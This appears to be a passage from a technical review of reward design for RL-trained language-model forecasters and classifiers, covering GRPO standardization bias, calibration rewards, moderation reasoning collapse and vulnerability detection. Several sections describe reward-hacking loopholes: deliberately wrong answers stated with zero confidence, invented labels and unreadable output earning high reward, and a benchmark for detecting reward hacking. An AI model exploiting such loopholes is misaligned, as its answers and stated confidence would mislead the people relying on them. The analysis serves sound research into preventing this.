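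A plain right-or-wrong reward causes the same problem when the operator uses the model's probability of producing each label as the forecast. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) expects such a model to be overconfident, because the reward measures accuracy. It also describes a correction that subtracts the model's probability for the sampled label from the reward. The average update then follows half the gradient of the Brier score. But with two labels and no reasoning, each group would contain only two reward levels, so standard GRPO would cancel the correction. When the labels are known and the model doesn't need to reason, a team can avoid the issue by training on the scoring rule directly, without sampling.

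### One reward, four algorithms

Bereket and Leskovec used the log score as the reward in two experiments. The first used a synthetic task with 10,000 questions in 20 categories. Each category had its own rate of positive answers, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In place of a language model, a table of adjustable numbers produced one of 99 forecasts, from 0.01 to 0.99, for each category.

In the second experiment, Qwen3-4B predicted the results of real experiments in which researchers had used CRISPR, a gene-editing technique, to turn down individual genes in human cells. The model was given the name of a gene and 15 marker genes that described a pattern of cell activity. It then stated the chance, from 1% to 99%, that turning down the named gene would strongly affect the pattern. Half the examples were positive, and the test genes were not in the training data. Each group had four rollouts.

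The table includes two new measures. Calibration error is the gap between the mean forecast and the actual frequency in each of ten forecast bins, averaged over the bins. AUROC is the chance that a random positive example gets a higher forecast than a random negative one, counting ties as half.

| Algorithm | Calibration error: synthetic | Calibration error: CRISPR | AUROC: synthetic | AUROC: CRISPR | Accuracy: synthetic | Accuracy: CRISPR |
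|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 75% | 67% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 75% | 67% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 75% | 68% |
| GRPO without standardization | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 75% | 68% |

On the synthetic task, the model trained with GRPO ended up forecasting 0.01 for every category with a true rate below 0.5 and 0.99 for every category with a true rate above 0.5. Rates spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 average 0.75, so a forecast of 0.99 is too high by 0.24 on average, almost exactly the calibration error in the table. Every forecast stayed on the correct side of 0.5, so accuracy did not change, and monitoring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

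An operator who flags categories at a 3% threshold would quickly notice the extreme forecasts, because a category with a true rate of 40% would get a forecast of 1% and never be flagged. Rescaling the forecasts afterwards would not help, because categories with true rates of 55% and 95% both get a forecast of 99%, and any rescaling would still give them the same number.

Bereket and Leskovec also checked whether clipping pushed the forecasts to the extremes. Results on the synthetic task were nearly identical whether they made one or ten updates per batch of rollouts, and whether clipping was loose or very tight. That leaves standardization as the difference between GRPO and the variant that worked.

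The CRISPR comparison is slightly unfair to GRPO because it tested all four models at step 180, where the other three had their best validation reward. GRPO's validation reward had started falling much earlier, reflecting damage that accuracy did not show. Keeping the checkpoint with the best log score would probably have produced a less extreme model.

### Why the bolder forecast wins

The smallest example has a true probability of 0.7 and a group of two rollouts, one forecasting 0.7 and the other 0.99. GRPO scores both against the same observed outcome:

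| Outcome | Chance | Log score of 0.7 | Log score of 0.99 | Advantage of 0.99, mean subtracted | Advantage of 0.99, standardized |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Event happens | 70% | −0.36 | −0.01 | +0.17 | +1 |
| Event does not happen | 30% | −1.20 | −4.61 | −1.70 | −1 |
| Average | | −0.61 | −1.39 | −0.39 | +0.40 |

The forecast of 0.99 scores slightly higher than the honest forecast 70% of the time and much lower 30% of the time, so the honest forecast has the better average score. Subtracting the mean preserves this order and gives 0.99 an average advantage of −0.39. Standardization makes the small gains and large losses the same size, which favors 0.99 because it gains more often than it loses. Larger groups do not help if they contain only these two forecasts, because each group still has only two reward levels.

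Bereket and Leskovec derive the general case. Let r(f, 1) be the score of forecast f if the event happens and r(f, 0) its score if it does not, and let μ₁ and μ₀ be the policy's average scores in those two cases. The true advantage of f is

p(r(f, 1) − μ₁) + (1 − p)(r(f, 0) − μ₀).

GRPO without standardization gives this on average, multiplied by the harmless constant (G − 1)/G. Standard GRPO gives approximately

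p(r(f, 1) − μ₁)/σ₁ + (1 − p)(r(f, 0) − μ₀)/σ₀,

where σ₁ and σ₀ are the typical standard deviations within a group when the event happens and when it does not. The approximation assumes a large group. If most forecasts are above 0.5, σ₀ is larger than σ₁, because log(1 − f) changes faster than log f in that range. Standardization therefore shrinks the penalty for overconfidence more than the reward for it.

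The size of the bias depends on how spread out the forecasts are. In simulations with a true probability of 0.7, Bereket and Leskovec found that standardization did little harm when the policy spread its forecasts evenly from 0.01 to 0.99. When forecasts were concentrated around 0.7, GRPO overestimated the advantage of more confident ones. It did so even more when forecasts were already close to 1, so the bias grows as the policy becomes more overconfident.

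They found the same pattern in the advantages with a Brier reward and suspected that it holds for all strictly proper scores, but did not prove it. A short calculation supports this for forecasts that are close together. Over a narrow range, any smooth proper score is almost a straight line that rises with the forecast f if the event happens and falls if it does not. Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards removes the line's steepness and keeps only its direction. A forecast one standard deviation above the group's average therefore gets an advantage of about +1 when the event happens and −1 when it does not, which averages to 2p − 1 if the event has probability p.

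This is the same 2p − 1 factor as in the improper reward that gave f or 1 − f. Standardization has in effect turned a proper score into an improper one, whether that score is log or Brier. The factor also has the same form as the 2b − 1 that drives an uninformative classifier towards its majority label.

### A replication with a larger model

The strongest later confirmation comes from *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model to search the news and forecast real events, some with more than two possible outcomes. *AlphaBet* shows that, in large groups, standardization trains the model toward the wrong probabilities. Each outcome's target becomes its true probability divided by the standard deviation of the scores when that outcome occurs, and the targets are then rescaled to add up to 1.

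When there are two outcomes and the forecasts are closely grouped, the target given by this formula moves each time the model reaches it. If the true probability is 0.7 and the model already forecasts 0.7, its target is 0.84. When the forecast reaches 0.84, the target becomes 0.93, and then 0.97. Ye and colleagues point out that with three or more outcomes, the distortion can also flatten the forecast or move probability from one outcome to another, so checking only for overconfidence can miss it.

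Ye and colleagues tested this on GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, using 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket. The model forecast most events on several dates, which gave 3,965 training tasks. The researchers trained the model with either the Brier score or the log score as the reward, each with and without standardization. With either reward, standardization made both scores progressively worse. It did not significantly change how often the outcome the model rated most likely was correct.

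They also split the Brier score into reliability, which measures how well stated probabilities match actual frequencies, and resolution, which measures how well forecasts separate events that turn out differently. Most of the damage was to reliability, and the forecasts had become too extreme. This agrees with the CRISPR experiment, although each study tested only one language model.

Without standardization, training raised the best model version's accuracy on 230 later events from 41.6% to 50.5% and cut its average Brier loss from 0.731 to 0.626. Brier loss runs from 0 to 2 when there are several outcomes.

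### RH-Detect, where training stayed stable

A run with no sign of collapse may look like counterevidence. Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *RH-Detect*, built a benchmark for detecting reward hacking in transcripts of AI systems, and in one experiment they trained Qwen3.5-4B with GRPO as a detector. The model reasons about a transcript and then gives a whole number from 0 to 100 as the percentage chance that it contains reward hacking. If p is that chance as a fraction and y is 1 for hacking and 0 otherwise, the reward is

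1 − (p − y)².

This is the Brier score plus a constant, so it is strictly proper. Quan and colleagues subtracted the group mean but did not divide by the standard deviation. They trained for one pass through 2,352 examples, with groups of eight and no penalty for drifting from the original model. They left one source, *School of Reward Hacks*, out of training to test whether the detector would generalize.

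AUROC rose from 0.862 to 0.879 on the 2,046 examples from the held-out source and from 0.679 to 0.714 on 251 examples from familiar sources. Neither gain was statistically significant, and both came from a single training run. Part of the improvement may come from formatting, because the model gave a readable number for 61% of the held-out examples before training and 68% afterwards, and Quan and colleagues scored every unreadable answer as 50%.

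The RH-Detect run most likely avoided the overconfidence seen in standard GRPO because it omitted standardization. The variant that was well calibrated in Bereket and Leskovec's experiments also omitted it, so the two results do not conflict. Using the Brier score instead of the log score probably matters little, since Ye and colleagues found that standardization did damage with both.

Other differences may have helped. A transcript usually either contains hacking or does not, so a good detector should often be close to certain, whereas a category with a true rate of 0.7 never justifies a forecast of 0.99. The run was also short, which would have left less time for a drift to develop. It used about 19,000 rollouts, compared with nearly 370,000 for the checkpoint that Bereket and Leskovec evaluated. Repeating the run with standardization switched on would distinguish between these explanations.

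The run is also weaker evidence of good calibration than it seems. Quan and colleagues report that the average reward stayed at about 0.7 to 0.8, with no drift towards an extreme solution. But under this reward, a model that always forecasts 50% earns exactly 0.75, as does a model that forecasts only 0% or 100% and is right three quarters of the time. Quan and colleagues evaluated the trained model with AUROC, which depends only on the order of the forecasts. A calibration error or a histogram would show more directly whether the forecasts had become extreme.

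A proper score favours honest forecasts on the training data, but their SFT results show that it does not guarantee calibration on new kinds of data. They fine-tuned the same model to answer yes or no, which in effect trains it on the log score, and tested each version on a source left out of its training. Average AUROC rose from 0.859 to 0.895, so the fine-tuned detectors ranked transcripts better. But some of the detectors' mistakes were so confident that average log loss (the log score with its sign reversed) rose from 0.55 to 1.37, which is worse than the 0.69 from always answering 50%.

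### Rewarding confidence together with correctness

Instead of forecasting an event, a model can give an answer and state how likely the answer is to be correct. If the reward covers only correctness, nothing trains the stated confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions about short passages, after removing some of the passages needed for the answers so that the model would often have good reason for doubt. They compared a right-or-wrong reward with one that also subtracts a Brier penalty:

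reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. The last two columns give averages over six other datasets:

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC of confidence | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
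| Correctness and Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model in the first row effectively had a constant policy for confidence, since its results are what one would expect if it claimed 100% confidence in every answer. With 63% of answers correct, such a model would have a calibration error of 0.37. Its AUROC would be 0.50 because its confidence could not separate right answers from wrong ones.

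The Brier penalty corrected most of the miscalibration and lowered accuracy by less than one point. Asking the model trained only on correctness to analyse its uncertainty barely helped, leaving a calibration error of 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward. The separate confidence model was almost as well calibrated on familiar questions, but it requires a second large model. On other datasets, the calibration error was still high, at 0.21.

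Damani and colleagues trained with GRPO but removed standardization, following earlier forecasting work. This probably mattered. When all the rollouts for a question give the same answer, the group is entirely right or entirely wrong. Across a set of such questions that look equally hard to the model, standardization would push confidence towards 100% if most of the answers are right and towards 0% if most are wrong.

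A model rewarded only for calibration can reach a degenerate solution in which it gives an answer that is certain to be wrong, states zero confidence and receives a perfect score. An answer with a 70% chance of being right, stated with 70% confidence, would earn −0.21 on average under the Brier score, less than the 0 for deliberate failure. Adding the correctness reward removes this problem, because an answer with probability p of being right, stated with confidence p, then earns p − p(1 − p), or p², on average. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

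The log score does not give the same guarantee, because its penalty is unbounded. When correctness is worth one point, an answer with an honestly stated probability earns more on average than a deliberately wrong one only if it has at least a 65% chance of being right. Raising the correctness reward to five points lowers this cut-off to about 2%, but no finite reward removes it.

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses the log score but blocks the loophole through its training procedure. The model first answers a question, and PPO then treats that answer as fixed and trains only the confidence, a whole number from 0 to 10. No update therefore rewards a worse answer, although training could still change later answers as a side effect, because the answers and the confidence depend on the same parameters. Damani and colleagues nonetheless list this method among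 those that could teach a model to answer wrongly on purpose.

Nobody seems to have observed a model exploiting this loophole in practice. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) notes that Damani and colleagues tested rewards that allow it but showed no concrete evidence of hacking on practical datasets. Later work such as *RL-ARC* (2026), which also uses confidence expressed during the reasoning, still combines correctness with a Brier penalty.

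The loophole is smaller for a classifier with two labels, because a model can reliably give the wrong label only if it can identify the right one. Under a Brier penalty alone, "violation" with 70% confidence and "no violation" with 30% confidence earn the same reward and imply the same probability of a violation. The choice of label becomes arbitrary, but an operator who reads the probability loses no information. If the scoring program accepts labels outside the list, though, the model can earn the maximum reward every time by inventing a label and stating zero confidence.

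Unreadable output creates a similar risk. Log and Brier rewards are never positive, so unreadable output that is given 0 scores at least as well as any forecast. Bereket and Leskovec gave such output the score of the worst possible forecast. Bani-Harouni and colleagues scaled their rewards to between −1 and 1 and gave unreadable output −3. Quan and colleagues excluded it from the group's mean and set its advantage to zero, so it was neither rewarded nor punished. That may be why a third of their detector's answers on the held-out source were still unreadable after training.

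## Content moderation with correct labels and vanishing reasoning

Rewarding a classifier for its final label can produce good labels with almost no reasoning. Liu and colleagues saw this at Meta when they trained Qwen models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on three production moderation tasks. They used GRPO without a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

When the reward depended on the label, explanations shrank over training from about 250 words to fewer than 50. Many were reduced to a few words with no content, followed by "true" or "false". Performance also soon stopped improving.

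### Why the explanations shrank

Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking, but the label reward does not depend on length, so something else must have favoured the short answers. Plausibly, the model often has its label before it starts to reason. Extra sentences would then rarely correct a wrong label and would occasionally replace a right one, so longer rollouts would earn slightly less on average. Training also had no drift penalty to push the explanations back towards their original length.

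Plain GRPO had the same effect in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), where responses shrank to almost nothing by the end of training. But the collapse did not occur in *GuardReasoner-Omni*, in which Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a guardrail, a model that checks whether a user's request and an AI assistant's reply are harmful. They also switched off the drift penalty, yet the average output stayed at 280 tokens after GRPO with an accuracy reward.

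The missing penalty alone therefore doesn't explain what happened at Meta. The guardrail had first gone through three passes of SFT on 181,000 examples with written reasoning, which probably made it less likely to stop explaining its answers. Reinforcement learning also used only examples where its sampled answers disagreed, and reasoning is more likely to affect the label on those.

Liu and colleagues found that starting with SFT kept the reasoning coherently structured in moderation too. Models that went straight to reinforcement learning increasingly ignored their instructions and wrote unstructured or off-topic text. But the models that had SFT first made more factual errors, because they wrote plausible arguments, unsupported by the post or the rule, for the expected label.

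### Fewer claims, fewer errors

The shrinking explanations also made one quality measure look better. Liu and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro and a specialized hallucination detector to check the model's reasoning for false statements. The measured error rate fell during training because the model was making fewer statements, and the researchers conclude that its grasp of the facts had not improved.

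Suppose each factual claim independently has a 5% chance of being wrong. An explanation with 20 claims then has a 64% chance of containing at least one error, and one with three claims has a 14% chance. An explanation with no claims never contains an error. A team can avoid favoring shorter explanations by reporting errors per claim, together with the average number of claims.

### Rewarding the explanation as well as the label

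To keep the reasoning, Liu and colleagues replaced the label reward with a weighted sum of four terms:

- accuracy, for a label that matches the expert's
- format, for output with the reasoning and the answer in the expected structure
- length, for an explanation within a target range
- a rubric score for the reasoning itself.

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good explanation. In a profile-matching task, one criterion is whether the reasoning correctly compares the two profile pictures. Another language model usually judges the explanation, though some criteria can use human annotations. The rubric produces a single score for the whole explanation, including whether it follows the instructions and applies the rule correctly.

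Even when every label in a group is right, GRPO can still compare the responses by their rubric scores. The label score levelled off early in training, while the rubric score kept rising for most of the run.

The four terms have equal weights, so the label contributes a quarter of the reward. If each term runs from 0 to 1, a rollout with the wrong label and full marks on the other three terms earns 0.75, while a rollout with the right label and format, the wrong length and a rubric score of 0.4 earns 0.60. The formula therefore does not guarantee that a right label earns more than a wrong one, although a careful judge should mark down reasoning that leads to the wrong label.

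The table shows the results on Task 1, with the intervals for F1 in brackets:

| Model | Reward | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3 8B | Accuracy and format | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.49 (0.41–0.58) |
| Qwen3 8B | Plus length | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.49 (0.38–0.60) |
| Qwen3 8B | Plus length and rubric | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.61 (0.51–0.71) |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Accuracy and format | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.47 (0.40–0.55) |
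| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Plus length | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.54 (0.44–0.63) |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Plus length and rubric | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.60 (0.50–0.70) |

The full reward raised F1 by 0.12 for one model and 0.13 for the other. The intervals are wide, and those for the simplest and full rewards overlap for both models. If they are 95% intervals from independent tests, the margin of error on each gain is about 0.13, roughly as large as the gain. Comparing the versions post by post would probably give a smaller margin, since they presumably all labelled the same posts. The evidence favours the full reward, but how much it helps is uncertain.

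The evidence is weaker still for the separate reward terms. The length reward did not change Qwen3's F1, so longer explanations alone did not produce better labels for that model. It did help Qwen2.5-VL, which caught more violations at about the same precision. Adding the rubric raised precision by 0.13 for one model and 0.09 for the other. On Task 3, where human annotations could verify the rubric, adding it improved the area under the precision-recall curve (PRAUC), which summarizes precision across all levels of recall, by 4% over the accuracy and format rewards.

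The length and rubric terms may need to be used together. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, a rubric without a length penalty made responses grow without limit, while combining the two kept length stable. A judge that gives credit for each relevant step encourages the model to add steps, whether or not they affect the answer.

Rubrics also make training slower, because the judge has to read every rollout. At Meta, the judge's capacity limited how many rollouts a group could contain. The limit matters because performance on Task 1 rose from 0.17 with 8 rollouts per group to 0.65 with 64, then fell to 0.55 with 128.

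### Label scores with two peaks

An operator needs a score to set a threshold, usually the probability that the model assigns to the word "true" when it reaches the verdict. The scores Liu and colleagues obtained clustered near 0 and 1 because they mostly measured whether the model would copy the conclusion of its own reasoning.

Meta's main measure is the share of violations that the classifier catches when the threshold is set for 90% precision. That share can fall to zero when the scores cluster at two peaks. Suppose a model gives 100 posts a score of 0.99 and 80 of them are violations. Any threshold below 0.99 flags all 100 with 80% precision, and any threshold above it flags none. An operator who needs 90% precision therefore catches no violations, although the labels are mostly right.

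One remedy is to sample several explanations for the same post and average their scores. If six of eight explanations lead to a score of 0.99 and two lead to 0.01, the average is 0.745, which reflects the disagreement. The average estimates the probability of a violation given the post, whereas each single score also depends on one explanation.

On Task 2, averaging four samples raised recall at 90% precision by only 0.05 compared with one deterministic answer, and averaging 32 did no better than averaging four. A single random sample already raised recall by 0.03, so averaging itself added about 0.02. Averaging eight samples gained only 0.03 over the deterministic answer, which suggests that differences of this size are partly noise.

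Taking a majority vote over sampled labels may help little after reinforcement learning. On Task 2, Liu and colleagues measured how often at least half of the sampled labels were right. After SFT, this rose from 0.72 with one sample to 0.77 with 32. After further reinforcement learning, it rose only from 0.82 to 0.83, because training had made the model give its majority answer more consistently.

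The second remedy is to ask the model to decide twice. After reasoning, the model writes a first decision, answers narrower questions (such as whether the content contains a URL) and then writes a final decision. The operator uses the score of the final decision. On Task 3, recall at 90% precision rose from 0.05 to 0.59, and PRAUC from 0.77 to 0.89. The narrower answers probably help because they put specific evidence between the two decisions, so weak evidence can lower the final score.

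The rise in PRAUC is a better guide to the size of this improvement. A model with a PRAUC of 0.77 already works fairly well, and its precision may have stayed just under 90% over a wide range of thresholds, in which case a modest improvement could lift a long stretch of the curve above 90%. The same measure is also sensitive to other training choices. On Task 1 it rose from 0.18 to 0.81 when the batch size grew from 128 to 1,024, so a team whose classifier has stopped improving should check the batch size before blaming the reward.

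Both remedies only change how the operator reads the model's scores, whereas a proper scoring rule would train the model to state accurate probabilities.

### Training on the posts that divide the model

Liu and colleagues also asked which examples are worth training on. Before training, they sampled six answers to each of 677 posts from Task 1, two at each of three levels of randomness. They called a post easy if all six labels were right, hard if all six were wrong, and disputed otherwise. They then trained Qwen3 8B on different subsets:

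| Training set | Examples | F1 | PRAUC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 677 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Easy and disputed | 601 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Easy only | 566 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Disputed only | 61 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

The 61 disputed posts matched the full set, as the arithmetic of silent groups would suggest. (The mismatch in the published counts would disappear if there were 540 easy posts.)

Dropping the hard posts while keeping the rest changed F1 from 0.87 to 0.86, so the table does not support Liu and colleagues' conclusion that removing hard posts consistently improves performance. The large gap is between the three sets that contain the disputed posts and the one that doesn't.

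The F1 scores are also much higher than those in the reward comparison, where the same model on the same task reached at most 0.61. Liu and colleagues do not explain the difference. Scores can still be compared within each table, but the 0.88 is not evidence that filtering helps more than a rubric does.

Other moderation teams disagree about whether to train on hard posts. Zhu and colleagues sampled eight answers per example and kept only the examples with mixed results, much as Meta did. *BLM-Guard* (2026), which moderates short video advertisements, instead collects examples that the model gets wrong in all four sampled attempts. Most of these would provide no learning signal under a label reward, but *BLM-Guard* also rewards how well the reasoning follows a set of principles. The model can therefore still learn from them, though it may only learn to argue better for the wrong label.

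### Is short reasoning a fault?

If the labels are right, a team might welcome shorter explanations, because they take less compute to generate and let a system that checks every post reach a verdict sooner. Reasoning does not always improve the labels either. In *ExPO-HM*, Mei, Sun and colleagues (2025) used several methods to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to detect hateful memes. On their main dataset, SFT on labels alone reached an F1 of 75.0, compared with 74.5 for GRPO with explanations.

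Short reasoning is a problem when a moderator reviewing a flagged post, or a user appealing the decision, needs to know which part of the rule the post breaks. The practical problem is how to remove padding while keeping the reasons.

Zhu and colleagues penalize length only when the answer is completely correct. Their guardrail gives two verdicts, one on the request and one on the reply, and each correct verdict earns 0.5. If both are correct and the output has L tokens, with L above 250, the reward falls by

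0.4 × tanh((L − 250) / 250).

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1, so the penalty grows smoothly and never exceeds 0.4. A correct output of 500 tokens earns 0.70, and an extremely long one still earns at least 0.60. That is more than the 0.50 for getting only one verdict right, so the model never gains by giving up a correct verdict to shorten its output. Outputs with a wrong verdict have no length penalty, so the model can reason at length about examples it has not solved.

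| Model size | Training | F1 on requests | F1 on replies | Average tokens |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3B | SFT | 85.3 | 71.5 | 278 |
| 3B | GRPO, accuracy only | 86.2 | 71.4 | 281 |
| 3B | GRPO with length penalty | 86.2 | 72.8 | 177 |
| 7B | SFT | 85.4 | 71.8 | 280 |
| 7B | GRPO, accuracy only | 86.1 | 73.1 | 280 |
| 7B | GRPO with length penalty | 86.4 | 72.9 | 177 |

The penalty shortened the reasoning by 37% with almost no loss in F1, so the guardrail did not need the removed text for its labels. Zhu and colleagues give examples of the reasoning but do not measure its quality, so their results do not establish that the remaining text is a good explanation. There is some reason to doubt that it is, because the guardrail learned from arguments written to fit a known label. The larger models that wrote the SFT explanations had already seen the correct labels and had instructions not to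 mention them.

### Length penalties that cause collapse

A similar penalty can destroy a model's reasoning. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, compared 11 reward designs by training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics for 1,200 steps, in groups of 16. In several designs, a correct answer earned a bonus of up to 0.3 for being short. Some designs also made the reward for a wrong answer depend on its length, with a weight between 0.01 and 0.10. The table gives results on 500 test problems:

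| Reward | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before training | 88.8% | 5,553 |
| Accuracy only | 88.8% | 4,091 |
| Bonus for short correct answers, first run | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| Bonus for short correct answers, second run | 59.6% | 591 |
| Same bonus, wrong-answer weight 0.01 | 65.8% | 901 |
| Same bonus, wrong-answer weight 0.10 | 66.2% | 1,453 |

A length weight of 0.01 did as much damage as a weight of 0.1, possibly because of GRPO's standardization. When all 16 answers are wrong, their rewards differ only because of length. Dividing by the standard deviation then removes the weight, just as it removes the size of a misclassification penalty, so tiny differences in length have as much influence as correctness would in a group with both right and wrong answers.

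Lee and colleagues conclude that length terms on wrong answers are the main cause of collapse, and that every design with a continuous term of this kind collapsed. Their evidence is less clear than it looks. The formula they print for these runs gives longer wrong answers a higher reward, the opposite of the pressure they describe. One of the collapsed designs, GRPO-LEAD, gave every wrong answer −1 regardless of length. They also argue that advantages grow without limit as the answers approach the same length, but a standardized advantage in a group of 16 cannot exceed about 3.9.

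The second run with a bonus only for correct answers suggests a broader cause. When all 16 answers are correct, the bonus is again the only difference between their rewards, so standardization favours the shortest answer whatever the size of the bonus. This pressure continues as answers get shorter, because the bonus keeps growing until they reach zero tokens.

The guardrail's penalty has the same weakness above 250 tokens. In a group of eight correct outputs, one of 260 tokens among seven under 250 gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as one wrong answer among seven right ones. But once all eight are correct and under 250 tokens, their rewards are equal and shorter outputs gain no further advantage. This threshold may explain why the guardrail's output length settled at 177 tokens instead of collapsing, although the two studies also differ in task, model and starting length. Lee and colleagues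 also found that fixed-threshold penalties stayed stable.

The paper's solution, ACOER, adjusts how strongly it rewards brevity during training. It rewards brevity only in correct answers and measures length against a budget that follows the recent average length but never drops below 512 tokens. The weight on brevity rises by 2% at a time while accuracy holds and falls by 5% when accuracy drops by two points or more. The model kept an accuracy of 88.4% with 2,134 tokens, 62% fewer than before training. On the hardest problems, accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6%, so some of the removed reasoning had been useful.

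In the collapsing runs, the share of groups with identical rewards passed 50% about 200 steps before accuracy fell, while in stable runs it stayed below 35%. A moderation team could log this share and average length as a possible early warning, though a good classifier also produces many such groups.

### Explanations that settle the decision

Mei and colleagues tried to reward explanations for being useful, without a judge to read them. Their idea is that a good explanation should leave little doubt about the label. They measure the remaining doubt as the entropy of the model's decision after it has written the explanation. Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when both labels are equally likely. The reward adds up to 0.2 to the usual points for accuracy and format:

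| Decision | Nearly certain (about 99% or more) | Doubtful (about 89% or less) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct | +0.20 | 0 |
| Wrong | −0.05 | +0.20 |

Between these two levels, the bonus changes in proportion to the entropy. A wrong answer can therefore receive some reward if the model is uncertain, but always less than a correct answer.

This reward is one of three parts of their method, ExPO-HM. The first is SFT on a short manual that defines each kind of attack, such as mocking a group or presenting it as subhuman. GRPO then spends the first half of training on naming the kind of attack or the group under attack, before it mixes in the yes-or-no question. The entropy reward applies throughout. The table adds the parts one at a time for the 7-billion-parameter model. A language model compared each explanation with a human one to give the explanation score:

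| Training | F1, hateful or not | F1, kind of attack | Explanation score (of 10) | Entropy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GRPO | 74.5 | 61.2 | 5.2 | 0.263 |
| Plus manual | 75.8 | 70.8 | 5.6 | 0.092 |
| Plus detailed questions first | 78.4 | 74.3 | 5.8 | 0.056 |
| Plus entropy reward | 81.1 | 75.6 | 6.2 | 0.026 |

The order of the questions also affected answer length. Standard GRPO gave answers averaging 28 tokens on the yes-or-no task, and starting with the detailed questions raised this to 52. A model can use reasoning to identify the target of an attack, but may not need it to answer yes or no. Starting with the detailed questions is another way to prevent collapse, and it requires labels for the details but no length reward or judge.

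ExPO-HM also frees teams that need explanations from having to accept worse labels. It scored 81.1 on this dataset, against 80.2 for RA-HMD, the best label-only system in the comparison. On two other meme datasets, its lead was 1.3 and 0.9 points. A team that never reads explanations would still gain little by switching.

The entropy reward encourages the two-peaked scores that Meta's remedies try to reduce. When a label is more likely to be right than wrong, the model gets the most reward by being almost 99% certain of it, even if the label has only a 60% chance of being right. After training, the average entropy was 0.019 for correct decisions and 0.048 for wrong ones, so the model was typically more than 99% certain even when it was wrong. Mei and colleagues nonetheless report better calibration, with the Brier loss falling from 0.287 under GRPO to 0.214. Better accuracy could explain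 this drop, since a model that is certain of everything and right 81% of the time has a Brier loss of 0.19. To set a threshold, an operator would still have to average the model's scores over several explanations.

Low entropy is also an imperfect sign of a good explanation. "This meme is hateful" fully determines the decision but gives no reason for it. Lower entropy did correlate with higher explanation scores (−0.78) across 60 results from different models and training methods, but those results compare whole systems. A better system can have both lower entropy and higher scores even if the entropy of a single explanation is a poor guide to its quality.

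Three human annotators per example judged whether the label followed from the explanation, and found that it did in 96% of cases for GRPO and 100% for ExPO-HM. They also rated how much the explanation helped them understand the meme, on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means that a moderator could use the explanation only after major edits. GRPO averaged 1.6 and ExPO-HM 2.2. Explanations can therefore support their labels almost every time and still be of little use. Checking an explanation against a known reason, as some vulnerability detectors do with the cause of a flaw, is a stricter test than checking whether it supports the label.

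## Vulnerability detection and rewards for the stated cause

A vulnerability detector classifies program code by whether it contains a flaw that an attacker could exploit. For known flaws, a public database entry usually describes the cause, and the repair shows which lines the programmers changed. A reward can therefore depend on whether the model named the real cause as well as whether it chose the right label.

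In CVE-2024-46769, a typical example from the Linux kernel, a function requests memory for a device's name and uses the result without checking whether the request failed, which can crash the system. The repaired version adds little more than the missing check. A model that calls the vulnerable version unsafe because of an imagined problem elsewhere is right by luck, but a reward based only on the yes-or-no label still gives it full reward. On balanced data, random guessing earns full reward half the time.

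### Right labels, wrong flaws

*From SFT to RL* (Li, Yu and Wang, 2026) measured how often a model correctly labels code as vulnerable but gives the wrong cause. An untrained Qwen3-4B correctly called the code vulnerable in 138 of 400 answers, but only 15 of those 138 (11%) described the real cause. Of these 15, 7 also named the right type of flaw and 8 named the wrong type. Another 9 answers named the right type but gave an explanation unrelated to the real flaw.

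Larger models do better, but they still often call code vulnerable without identifying the right cause. In *VULPO*, Li and colleagues checked 6,560 answers from DeepSeek-R1. The model correctly called the code vulnerable in 5,527 of them and gave the right cause in about a third of those. Conventional tools have the same problem. Flawfinder, which searches for risky function names, flagged 204 of 984 vulnerable samples and identified the real cause in 16.

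Suppose all eight rollouts for a sample classify it as vulnerable, but only one gives the right cause. A label reward gives all eight the same score, so their advantages are zero and the group provides no learning signal. A reward for the cause gives the rollout with the right cause an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven −0.38 each.

### Four rewards for the same answer

Li and colleagues compared four rewards on Qwen3-4B, using standard GRPO after SFT. They trained on 15,594 samples of C and C++ code and tested on 1,970 newer ones. Every vulnerable function came with its repaired version, so half the samples were positive. The input also included surrounding code, such as the functions that the target function calls.

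| Reward | How it scores an answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Label | +1 for the right yes-or-no answer, otherwise −1 | Ended below the SFT model |
| Flaw type | +1 for the right type or a closely related one, otherwise −1 | Called nearly everything safe |
| Cause | +1 if a judge model finds that the explanation matches the record, otherwise −1 | Improved steadily |
| Specification | −0.4 to +1, using a checklist written for each sample | Improved fastest |

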